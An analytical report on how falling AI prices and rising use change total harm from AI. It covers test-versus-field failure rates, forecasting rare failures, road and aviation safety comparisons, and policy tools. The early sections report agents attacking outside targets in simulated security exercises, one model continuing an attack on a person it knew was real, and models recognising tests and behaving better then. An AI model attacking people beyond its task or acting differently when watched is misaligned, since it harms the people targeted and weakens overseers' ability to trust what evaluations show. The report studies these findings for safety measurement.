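In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated security exercises and ran eight models through them to see whether the behaviour was a fluke. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. When an agent held back, they also examined why.

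| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
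| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it met or expected obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A more capable model might get past them. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 7% to 32% over three generations, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest greater capability may partly explain the increase. A low failure rate in a weak model is therefore poor evidence that its successor will be safe.

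Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. In Anthropic's recreation of its own incident, the rate of severe actions fell from about 80% for Mythos 5 to 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, a drop of just over 60%. In UK AISI's exercises, it fell from 60% to 1% or less for the same models, a drop of more than 98%. Anthropic's pre-release assessment found that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8, but the rates in UK AISI's exercises were 60% for Mythos 5 and 8% for Opus 4.8. An estimate of harm per use based on one of these tests could therefore be wrong by a factor of 30 or more for another.

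In another experiment, the researchers restarted the original incident just before the attack and added to the agent's summary of its work so far. Sixteen additions indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, the attack rate fell from 100% to 12% (three of 25 samples).

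### Why a test rate is not a field rate

Test designers choose hard cases because easy ones are little help in telling which model is better. OpenAI says that the error rates on its mental health tests do not represent average traffic. Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, far below the double-digit rates in many tests of agents. But the units differ, because a completion is one response from the model, and an agent may need 100 of them to finish a task. If failures were independent, a rate of 0.01% per completion would mean about 1% per task.

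Tests also often leave out safeguards. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. A model without safeguards therefore attempts harmful actions more often than customers would see it succeed, unless an attacker has found a way around the filters.

The mix of uses can change the field rate even when the model stays the same, and cheaper AI makes such shifts more likely. Suppose 99% of tasks fail harmfully once in a million and 1% fail harmfully once in 10,000. The average is about two failures per million tasks. If the risky share grows to 5%, the average rises to about six. A new model that halves both failure rates brings the average down to about three, which is still 50% higher than at the start. Tests on either kind of task would show that the new model is safer, even though the average task has become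 more dangerous.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. In UK AISI's exercises, Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models mentioned this much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement in behaviour is general and how much is limited to tests.

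Let a be the share of test cases that a model recognises, f its failure rate when it does not recognise the test, and g its failure rate when it does. The measured rate is

(1 − a)f + ag.

If the model recognises 90% of cases and always behaves well in those, a true failure rate of 10% shows up as 1%.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models recognise tests by examining their internal state during behavioural audits. Treating the situation as a test appeared to influence a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether recognition made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

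The sandbox result can be roughly corrected for recognition. If Mythos 5.2 recognised 43% of the scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of those, its failure rate in the rest was 3.1%/0.57, or 5.4%, which is still 86% below Mythos 5's 39%. Recognition could explain the whole fall only if Mythos 5.2 had recognised 92% of the scenarios. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but the 43% comes from a different set of tests, and the share could have been much higher in the sandbox.

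A test rate can also be too high, because a model may attack when it concludes that the target is fake but hold back when the target is real. In 89% of UK AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32% rate is hard to interpret. Correctly identifying fake targets is reassuring only if the model can also recognize real ones. In both UK AISI's and Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly described real targets as simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real.

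### What a clean test can rule out

The worst harms are rare, so a test may well find no failures at all. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean test of 1,000 trials therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million clean trials. A model that handles a million tasks a day at that rate still fails about once a day.

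Five of the seven models in UK AISI's July exercise did nothing out of bounds in 44 runs combined. If the runs were evenly divided, each model had about nine. Nine clean runs are consistent with a true rate of up to 28%, which is higher than the 21% observed for Mythos 5. (For so few trials, the exact formula is better than 3/n, which gives 33%.) The exercise shows that Mythos 5 behaved badly, but it gives little evidence about whether any one of those five was safer.

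Measuring improvement takes even more trials than setting an upper limit. Suppose an old model fails once in a million tasks and a new one fails half as often. A researcher needs about 50 million trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many trials would produce about 50 failures from the old model and 25 from the new one. Falling prices help, since three million trials cost $300,000 at 10 cents each and $3,000 at a tenth of a cent. But the trials have to resemble real use, and long agent tasks cost far more than single questions.

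### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A model's answers to the same question vary, so a question that produced a safe answer once may produce a dangerous one on the hundredth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore estimates the probability that each test question produces a bad answer, called the elicitation probability. This provides more information about each question than recording only whether it produced a bad answer.

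Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries usually contains worse ones. To forecast how bad the worst will be, Jones and colleagues give each query a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

where p is its elicitation probability. For many kinds of random variable, extreme value theory predicts that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits that line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extends it to the number of queries expected in real use.

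For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln p by three-quarters, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failure.

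Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then compared forecasts from small subsets with the results on much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries rather than only the worst ones.

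The method also worked on a different kind of failure, tested by giving models various instructions and asking them multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Its forecast probabilities were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model's choice on such a question may not match what it would do as an agent.

Small risks can also add up across many queries, even when no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. More use of the same kind therefore reveals failures too rare to appear in a small test, without raising the average harm per use.

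The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while popular AI services handle billions a day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue but haven't tested it at that scale. Their simulated attackers also didn't adapt to the model's replies, as a determined criminal would. An error of up to a factor of ten is small enough to judge whether a failure will probably appear after release, but too large to tell whether harm per use has halved.

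The most important assumption is that test queries come from the same mix as real ones. When cheaper AI attracts new kinds of users, a sample of last year's traffic no longer represents this year's. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast continuously on current traffic to capture new uses as they appear. This would work for customers of a monitored service, but not for criminals who run open-weight models themselves.

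## Combining volume and harm per use into total exposure

Total exposure falls only if harm per use falls by a larger factor than use grows. Commercial aviation has met that condition for decades, but American roads didn't meet it in any decade between 1930 and 1970. AI use is growing much faster than driving or flying did, so even a large drop in harm per use may not reduce total exposure. Rough estimates suggest that exposure has recently fallen for replies to people in crisis and risen for unauthorised actions by agents and for bulk fraud, but the evidence is too weak to rule out the opposite trend in any of the three cases.

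### Break-even growth

If use grows by a factor g and harm per use changes by a factor f, exposure changes by a factor of g × f. It stays level when f = 1/g, so the fall in harm per use needed to break even is

1 − 1/g.

*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank with a fixed budget of $2 million for AI contract review. Its supplier cuts token prices tenfold, and the bank reviews ten times as many contracts for the same money. If the chance of a costly error per review stays the same, total expected losses also rise tenfold. To keep them level, the bank would have to cut the expected loss per review by 90%.

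The table applies the formula to growth rates for AI. The Google figures and the 27-fold figure come from Dubach, and the 44-fold figure comes from EconoTimes.

| Growth in use | Where it comes from | Fall in harm per use needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | one year of falling prices (factor of 5.3) at an elasticity of 0.2 | 29% |
| 2.3-fold | the same price fall at an elasticity of 0.5 | 57% |
| 4.6-fold | tokens through Google's model APIs, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 78% |
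| 6.7-fold | tokens across all Google products, year to May 2026 | 85% |
| 27-fold | weekly tokens on OpenRouter, yearly rate over 20 months | 96% |
| 44-fold | paid tokens on OpenRouter, January to November 2026 | 98% |

The last four rows count tokens, not tasks. If the average task on Google's APIs used twice as many tokens as a year earlier, the number of tasks grew only 2.3-fold, and the break-even fall in harm per task is 57%.

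Small differences between large percentage cuts in harm per use can have a large effect on total exposure. After 44-fold growth in use, harm per use must fall by about 98% to keep exposure from rising, and a 95% fall leaves exposure 2.2 times as high as it was.

If harm per use falls to a fraction f of its old level, use can grow by a factor of 1/f before total exposure exceeds its old level. A 65% fall in harm per use lets use grow to 2.9 times its old level, an 80% fall to 5 times, and a 92% fall to 12.5 times.

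### American roads

US road statistics give a long record of volume, risk and total harm. The last two columns of the table show how much deaths per mile needed to fall to offset the previous decade's growth in driving, and how much they fell.

| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths | Fall in rate needed | Actual fall in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 206 | 15.12 | 31,204 | | |
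| 1940 | 302 | 10.89 | 32,914 | 32% | 28% |
| 1950 | 458 | 7.24 | 33,186 | 34% | 34% |
| 1960 | 718 | 5.06 | 36,399 | 36% | 30% |
| 1970 | 1,109 | 4.74 | 52,627 | 35% | 6% |
| 1980 | 1,527 | 3.35 | 51,091 | 27% | 29% |
| 1990 | 2,144 | 2.08 | 44,599 | 29% | 38% |
| 2000 | 2,747 | 1.53 | 41,945 | 22% | 26% |
| 2010 | 2,967 | 1.11 | 32,999 | 7% | 27% |
| 2020 | 2,904 | 1.34 | 38,824 | none | rose 21% |

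Driving became safer per mile in every decade up to 2010, yet yearly deaths kept rising until they peaked at 54,589 in 1972. The death rate fell by similar amounts in the 1950s (30%) and the 2000s (27%). Deaths rose by 10% in the 1950s because driving grew by 57%, and they fell by 21% in the 2000s because driving grew by only 8%. Apart from the 1980s, when the rate fell unusually fast, the later decline in deaths came more from slower growth in driving than from faster progress in safety.

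Between 1921 and 2024, deaths per mile driven fell by 95%, but miles driven grew 60-fold, so yearly deaths tripled. Deaths per mile would have had to fall by about 98% to keep yearly deaths level.

Less use does not guarantee less harm either. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, Americans drove 11% fewer miles but road deaths rose 7%, perhaps because emptier roads let people drive faster. Deaths peaked again in 2021 and have since fallen. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts the total for 2025 at 36,640, 6.7% lower than in 2024 but still 11% higher than in 2010.

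### Peltzman and risk compensation

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have safety features including seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and dual braking systems, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that these rules had saved no lives overall.

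Peltzman reasoned that drivers weigh the benefits of driving fast or carelessly against the expected harm from an accident. A safer car reduces that harm, so its driver takes more risks, a response known as risk compensation. Occupants are better protected in a crash, but more pedestrians and others outside the car die. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident of in 1975, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". The abstract of his monograph from that year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), more cautiously describes the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking.

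Suppose a safety measure would cut harm per use by a share r if nobody changed their behaviour, and that riskier behaviour cancels a share b of the gain. Harm per use then falls by

r × (1 − b).

Peltzman claimed that b equals 1. Graham and Garber (1984) noted in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* that many researchers also believed the standards had failed to save lives.

Peltzman inferred the offset from national trends in deaths and economic conditions. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that other researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths from seat belts and from the required designs. Stronger evidence came from *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), which used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978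 and controlled for the type and age of each vehicle. Cars subject to the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, which should have become more common if drivers had become much more reckless. The study linked the standards to about 37,000 fewer deaths.

This is good evidence against full offset, but a partial offset could still have occurred, since the standards might have saved even more lives if drivers had not responded.

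People who use AI agents may compensate in a similar way. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without manual approval about twice as often as new users do. Suppose a new model makes 80% fewer harmful mistakes, but its users check less, so each mistake is twice as likely to do damage. Harm per use then falls by 60% instead of 80% (b is 25%), and break-even growth drops from 5 times to 2.5 times. Laboratory tests measure r without the offset because they leave out users, so only data from real use include it.

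### Commercial aviation

Airlines have the best record of any large industry at making harm fall faster than volume grows. The rates and deaths in the table come from Hayes's *Flying safer than ever*, and multiplying the two gives the passenger numbers.

| Period | Passengers per year | Risk of death per passenger | Passenger deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | about 1.8 billion | 1 in 1.8 million | about 1,000 |
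| 2000–09 | about 2.4 billion | 1 in 3.5 million | 680 |
| 2010–19 | about 3.9 billion | 1 in 12.9 million | 304 |
| 2020–24 | about 3.7 billion | 1 in 27 million | 137 |

Between the 2000s and the 2010s, passenger numbers grew by about 65%, so the risk of death per passenger had to fall by 39% to keep total deaths constant. It fell by 73%, so deaths more than halved.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which compares the decade to 2025 with the decade before it, allows a direct check of the multiplication. The fatal accident rate fell by 60% and departures rose by 22%, which implies a 51% fall in fatal accidents (0.4 × 1.22 = 0.49), and Boeing reports about 50%. The rate for all accidents fell by 35%, which implies a 21% fall in their number, and Boeing reports about 20%.

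The MIT professor Arnold Barnett estimates that the risk of dying on a flight has fallen by about 7% a year since the late 1960s, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. That decline offsets passenger growth of up to 7.5% a year. Passenger numbers grew by about 3.6% a year between 1990 and 2024, so total deaths fell. By Hayes's estimate, the risk per passenger is now one-seventeenth of its level 30 years ago. If tokens through Google's APIs kept growing 4.6-fold a year, that growth would cancel an improvement of the same size in less than two years.

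Barnett credits collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of regulators and accident investigators. Werfelman, in *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, adds confidential systems for reporting mistakes and campaigns against specific kinds of crash, such as flying a working plane into the ground. Progress was fastest in the early years. Boeing figures that Werfelman cites show the fatal accident rate falling from more than 35 per million departures in 1959 to fewer than five in 1969, a drop of at least 86%. A young technology can therefore become safer very quickly, but a drop of that size would offset only about sevenfold growth in use over the decade.

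The average also depends on where people fly. In the countries with the weakest safety records, Barnett found 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as in the safest group. If those countries' share of boardings rose from 10% to 20%, and all other boardings were in the safest group, the world average would rise by 78% without any country becoming more dangerous. Werfelman reports that traffic is growing strongly in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, and that some regulators may struggle to keep up.

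One year is weak evidence of the trend, because a single crash can dominate it. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, counted 4 fatal accidents in 2025, down from 10 the year before (Human Progress, *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025*), but total deaths rose (ICAO, *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*). The airline association IATA (2026), which defines accidents differently, counted 394 deaths on board, compared with 244 in 2024. More than half of them occurred in one Air India crash, which killed all but one of the 242 people on board, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). Boeing's total for the year is only 67, because it left that crash out while the official category was still "unknown or undetermined". Counts of AI incidents that include only those with an official finding will have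 similar gaps, with the largest for the worst and most recent events.

### How the three AI estimates work

Each estimate below sets exposure at the start of the period to 100. Exposure at the end is

100 × D × P × f,

where D is the growth in use from the demand shift, P is the growth in use from cheaper AI, and f is harm per use at the end as a fraction of its starting level. Without the price fall, exposure would be 100 × D × f. The difference between these two figures is the exposure due to cheaper AI. Prices at fixed capability fall by a factor of 5.3 a year in all three cases.

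Many of the inputs are assumptions, so the results are more useful as a guide to which inputs matter than as forecasts. One end of each range combines all the favourable inputs and the other combines all the unfavourable ones, so both extremes are unlikely.

### Replies to people in crisis

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its estimates, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). The 0.15% who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent were therefore about 1.2 million people a week. If that share stayed the same, ChatGPT would need about 2.3 billion weekly users to offset the 65% fall in non-compliant replies.

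The estimate covers one year from August 2025 and makes these assumptions:

- The demand shift increases crisis conversations by 30% (range 10% to 80%).
- The elasticity is 0.1 (range 0 to 0.2), because most people use ChatGPT free of charge. Cheaper computing affects them mainly by letting OpenAI offer more free use.
- Harm per conversation falls by 65%. The cautious end of the range is 52%, the reduction in undesired answers that clinicians found when they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on hard conversations.
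- Each non-compliant reply does as much harm as before, and the rate hasn't changed since the update.

Exposure falls from 100 to 54, with a range of 39 to 121. Without cheaper AI it would have fallen to 46, so the price fall adds 8. The growth in crisis conversations affects the result most, and OpenAI has not published a figure for it.

The 65% figure comes from real use, so it is a better input than the larger gains on some of OpenAI's tests. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases its existing models handled badly. A new model would look better on those cases even if it failed as often as the older models on others.

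Harm also depends on what happens after the reply. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers an outside report that ChatGPT's alerts to parents did not work as intended. If the alerts fail often, fixing them could reduce harm without changing the model's replies.

### Unauthorised actions by agents

Weekly users of Codex rose about fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Breaking even would therefore have required an 80% fall in harm per task. The estimate assumes:

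- Tasks grow in line with users, and agents keep the same permissions. If tasks per user also rose, exposure would be higher.
- At an elasticity of 0.5, five months of falling prices raise use by 42%, which leaves a 3.5-fold demand shift.
- Harm per task falls by 62.5%, as the rate of severe actions did between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in Anthropic's recreation of its own incident (from about 80% to 30%). The range runs from no improvement to a fall of 92%, the difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandbox.
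- Everyone switches to the safer model at once.

Exposure rises from 100 to 188, with a range of 40 to 500. Without the price fall it would have reached 132, so cheaper AI adds about 55. It adds 24 at an elasticity of 0.2 and 100 at 1.1. At the higher elasticity, exposure would have fallen slightly without cheaper AI.

The change in harm per task matters most by far, and the evidence for it is poor. The rates come from Anthropic's models, some of them released after June, but Codex runs on OpenAI's models. In UK AISI's exercises, the share of runs in which OpenAI's models attempted an attack rose from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. If real failures had risen by the same factor, exposure would be about 2,300. The range excludes that figure because GPT-6 Astra's test rate is hard to interpret, but it is still a reason not to assume that new models always fail less often.

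### Bulk fraud

There are no good counts of AI-assisted fraud, so this estimate starts from the attacker's costs instead of observed growth. It covers one year.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the cost of an attempt | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Elasticity of attempts with respect to their total cost | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Growth in attempts from cheaper AI (P) | 1.15 | 1.68 | 4.8 |
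| Growth in attempts from better tools and stolen access (D) | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Change in harm per attempt | −50% | −20% | +50% |

In the central case, harm per attempt falls because cheaper attempts let fraudsters pursue people who are harder to fool. More convincing messages offset part of that drop. The low case adds better filters, and in the high case persuasion improves faster than filters do.

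Exposure roughly doubles in the central case, from 100 to 202. It would have reached 120 without cheaper AI, so the price fall accounts for 82 of the 102 increase. The range runs from 57 to about 2,200. Of the three inputs, the response of attempts to cheaper AI affects exposure most, and nobody has measured it. Varying it alone moves exposure from 138 to 577.

The table puts the three cases together.

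| Case | Exposure without the price fall | Exposure with it | Range | Most important input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to people in crisis, one year | 46 | 54 | 39–121 | growth in crisis conversations |
| Unauthorised actions by agents, five months | 132 | 188 | 40–500 | change in harm per task |
| Bulk fraud, one year | 120 | 202 | 57–2,200 | response of attempts to cheaper AI |

These figures can't be added together because 100 stands for a different amount of harm in each row. A 20% rise in one kind of harm can outweigh a 50% fall in another.

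### A single catastrophic event

Multiplying uses by risk gives the expected number of harmful events. For an event so bad that one is already too many, the more useful number is the chance that it happens at all. If each of N uses independently has a probability p of causing it, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each use has a one-in-a-billion risk of causing a harmful event, the expected number of events over a billion uses is 1, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Doubling the number of uses doubles the expected number but raises the chance only to 86%. At 100 million uses, the chance is 9.5%, almost the same as the expected number of 0.1. Multiplying the risk per use by the number of uses therefore closely approximates the chance of at least one event when that chance is small.

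The break-even rule still holds, because for small p the chance of catastrophe depends only on the product N × p. But breaking even may not be enough, and for harms that nobody can undo, exposure has to keep falling. If exposure stays constant at a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, the chance over 30 years is 26%. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total over all future years stays just under 2%.

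Keeping the chance of any harm below 1% over a billion uses requires a risk per use of about one in 100 billion. A tester could confirm a risk that low only by running 300 billion trials without a harmful result.

### Shared failures

The formula assumes that uses fail independently, but copies of one model share their flaws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw that causes a catastrophe once in 100 million uses, and a 90% chance that it has none. The average risk is still one in a billion per use, but the chance of at least one catastrophe over a billion uses is 10% instead of 63%. If the flaw exists, it would cause about ten catastrophes on average over those uses, unless someone stopped the model after the first.

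Doubling the number of uses hardly changes the 10% risk, because a billion uses are already enough to trigger the flaw if the model has it. An estimate that treats failures as independent would overstate both the chance of a first catastrophe and how much halving use would reduce that chance.

### Saturation and overloaded checks

Some harms level off as attempts increase. A criminal can empty a bank account only once, and someone who receives ten fraudulent calls does not lose ten times as much as someone who receives one. Between April and mid-October, the number of personal records leaked in Japan was about twice the population. If those records were spread at random, about 88% of people would have been affected at least once. Doubling the number of leaked records would raise that to 98%, only about an eighth more people.

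Harm per use can also rise with volume when a safeguard has limited capacity. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that had to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up. Suppose reviewers can read 10,000 flagged conversations a day, and 10,000 arrive. If use and flagged conversations both grow 4.6-fold while the team stays the same size, 78% of the flagged conversations go unread. An estimate based on harm per use before the growth would leave out any resulting rise in harm per use.

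### When AI replaces something riskier

Total exposure counts the harm from AI and ignores the harm that would have happened without it. Suppose each use of AI has an expected harm h, and a share q of uses replace a human act with expected harm H. The net change per use is

h − q × H,

which is negative when q is greater than h/H.

Air travel shows how large this effect can be. In 2024 American roads had 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so a 500-mile drive had about a 1 in 168,000 chance of involving a death. In the two safer groups of countries in Barnett's study, the risk of death from flying was about 1 in 80 million per boarding. At those rates, flying reduces total deaths if more than about one flight in 480 replaces such a drive. The true ratio is less extreme because long drives mostly use motorways, which are safer than average roads. Growth in flying can therefore reduce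 total travel deaths even if it increases deaths in the air.

The share of AI uses that replace human work tends to fall as AI gets cheaper, so total harm can rise even if agents are safer than people and their error rate stays the same. Suppose agents make a harmful mistake in one task in 100,000, and people make one in 10,000. If agents do a million tasks, 200,000 of which replace human work, they cause 10 mistakes and prevent 20, a net decrease of 10. If prices then fall and agents do another three million tasks that nobody did before, they cause 40 mistakes in total and still prevent only 20, a net increase of 20.

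The comparison is much harder for crisis conversations. Some people who write to a chatbot would otherwise have called a helpline or told a friend, and others would have told nobody. The same reply could leave the first group worse off and the second better off, and OpenAI's figures don't distinguish the two groups.

### When cheaper AI pays for more checks

The estimates above treat the price of AI and harm per use as independent, but a lower price can also make safety measures affordable. Suppose a company could have a second model check each task for 2 cents, which would prevent 70% of an expected loss of 1 cent per task. The check costs more than the 0.7 cents it saves, so the company doesn't run it. If the price of AI falls by a factor of 5.3, the check costs about 0.4 cents and is worth running.

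With the check, harm per use falls by 70%. At an elasticity of 0.5, use grows 2.3-fold and total exposure falls by 31%. At an elasticity of 1.1, use grows 6.3-fold and total exposure rises by 88%.

The company will run the check only if it bears enough of the loss itself to justify the cost, so it may skip even a check that would prevent a lot of harm to customers or strangers. A second model may also miss the same errors as the first and prevent far less than 70%.

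### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Treating tokens as uses | The required fall in harm per use looks impossible, although users or completed tasks grew far less than tokens did. |
| Adding percentages instead of multiplying factors | A 50% rise in use and a 50% fall in harm per use appear to cancel, when exposure actually falls by 25%. |
| Mixing periods | A yearly fall in harm per use stands beside OpenRouter's 44-fold growth, which took 45 weeks and would be about 80-fold over a full year. |
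| Blaming cheaper AI for all growth | The estimated effect of price stays large even in months when prices barely moved. |
| Starting from an unusually bad model | Most of the improvement disappears when the comparison begins one model earlier or later. |
| Using test results where users check less than before | Test scores keep improving while incidents per task do not. |
| Judging the trend from one year | Removing a single event reverses the conclusion. |
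| Applying one failure rate to every kind of use | The estimate does not change when the mix shifts from drafting text to moving money. |
| Leaving out what AI replaced | The estimate would count a safer substitute for a dangerous job as pure added harm. |
| Giving one number without a range | Changing one input within the evidence turns a fall into a rise. |

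## Choosing measures that limit total exposure

Governments and companies can limit total exposure by raising the price of AI use, limiting the number of uses, or making harmful events less likely or less severe. Raising the price is usually the weakest option, because use seems to respond only moderately to price and many criminals don't pay it. For most legitimate uses, putting part of each efficiency gain into checks protects people at a lower cost. Limiting the number of uses makes most sense where failures would be severe and the checks aren't ready.

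| What the measure changes | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a use | taxes, liability | demand responds weakly to price |
| Number of uses | caps, identity checks, usage limits, staged release | users switch to other suppliers |
| Probability of harm | filters, automatic checks, safety standards | growth in use can cancel the gain |
| Severity of harm | spending limits for agents, payment delays, backups | little help against irreversible harm |

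### Taxes

A tax can cancel a rebound by reversing the drop in price that causes it. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, name taxes and caps as the two policies that effectively limit rebound. Like Luccioni and colleagues, they think efficiency alone won't shrink AI's footprint.

Energy policy offers a reason to pair efficiency measures with a price. Legal Planet (2011), an environmental law blog, explained that a carbon tax offsets the extra consumption that efficiency encourages, and that efficiency makes the tax easier for consumers to bear. If cars need half as much fuel per mile, a tax that doubles the price of fuel keeps the cost per mile the same, so drivers have no reason to drive more.

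AI prices fall too fast for a percentage tax to work this way. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 20% tax lowers use by 9%, while one year's price fall, by a factor of 5.3, raises it by 130%. Restoring the old price would take a tax of 430% after one year and about 2,700% after two. A fixed charge is more practical. For a task that first cost $1, a charge of 81 cents would restore the old price after one year, and 96 cents after two.

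Even a fixed charge does little to offset a shift in demand. If better models double use at an unchanged price and the elasticity is 0.5, the price must quadruple to bring use back to its old level. Inelastic demand keeps rebound small, but it also makes taxes less effective at reducing use.

A tax also prevents some useful tasks. When the price of a task falls from $1 to 19 cents, the additional tasks are worth between 19 cents and $1 to the people who run them. If each causes 1 cent of expected harm, a 1-cent charge stops only the tasks worth less than 20 cents. An 81-cent charge stops all the additional tasks, including some worth 80 cents more than they cost.

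The right charge therefore equals the expected harm per use, which varies widely between tasks. Suppose 99% of tasks each cause 0.01 cents of expected harm and the other 1% each cause 10 cents. Charging every task the average, 0.11 cents, would set the charge at 11 times the expected harm for low-risk tasks and about 1% of it for high-risk ones.

### Caps on computing and tokens

A cap on carbon emissions works well because every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage. Wiesner and colleagues suggest capping the energy available to data centres or giving institutions "compute budgets". Such a cap prevents backfire because total consumption can't exceed it.

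A cap on computing doesn't stop harm from rising, because computing is a poor proxy for harm. If better algorithms cut the computing needed per answer to a third each year, as Gundlach and colleagues roughly estimate, regulators would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year to hold the number of uses constant. A cap on tokens has a similar flaw, because companies can get more work out of each token by using better models.

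Capping computing in data centres has the advantage of also covering open-weight models running there. But Hot or Cool points out that cap-and-trade schemes prevent rebound only among the businesses they cover, and a national cap on computing wouldn't cover data centres abroad.

A cap also doesn't reward a company for becoming safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested two ways to slow AI, either limiting the computing used for AI research and development or blocking new models until their safeguards catch up. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

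### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for the harm its AI does, which adds expected damages to the cost of each use. Those damages don't fall with the price of tokens. Suppose a task needs $1 of computing and does 50 cents of expected harm, and the price of computing then falls tenfold. Without liability, a company whose price elasticity of demand is 0.5 runs 216% more tasks. With full liability, its cost per task falls only from $1.50 to 60 cents, and it runs 58% more. Damages now make up 83% of its cost, so it has a strong reason to reduce them.

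This result requires strict liability, under which companies pay for harm even if they were careful. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei supporting a fault-based rule instead. Companies would pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI regulation. A careful company would pay nothing for harm that occurs despite its care, however many tasks it runs, so fault-based liability lowers harm per use but does little to restrain volume.

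Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability isn't enough on its own. A company with $10 million in assets that causes $1 billion of harm can pay for only 1% of it, and compulsory insurance would cover only part of the rest. Victims may also be unable to prove which system harmed them. The case for AI liability rests mainly on this kind of reasoning, because there is little evidence yet of how AI companies respond to liability.

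### Identity checks and usage limits
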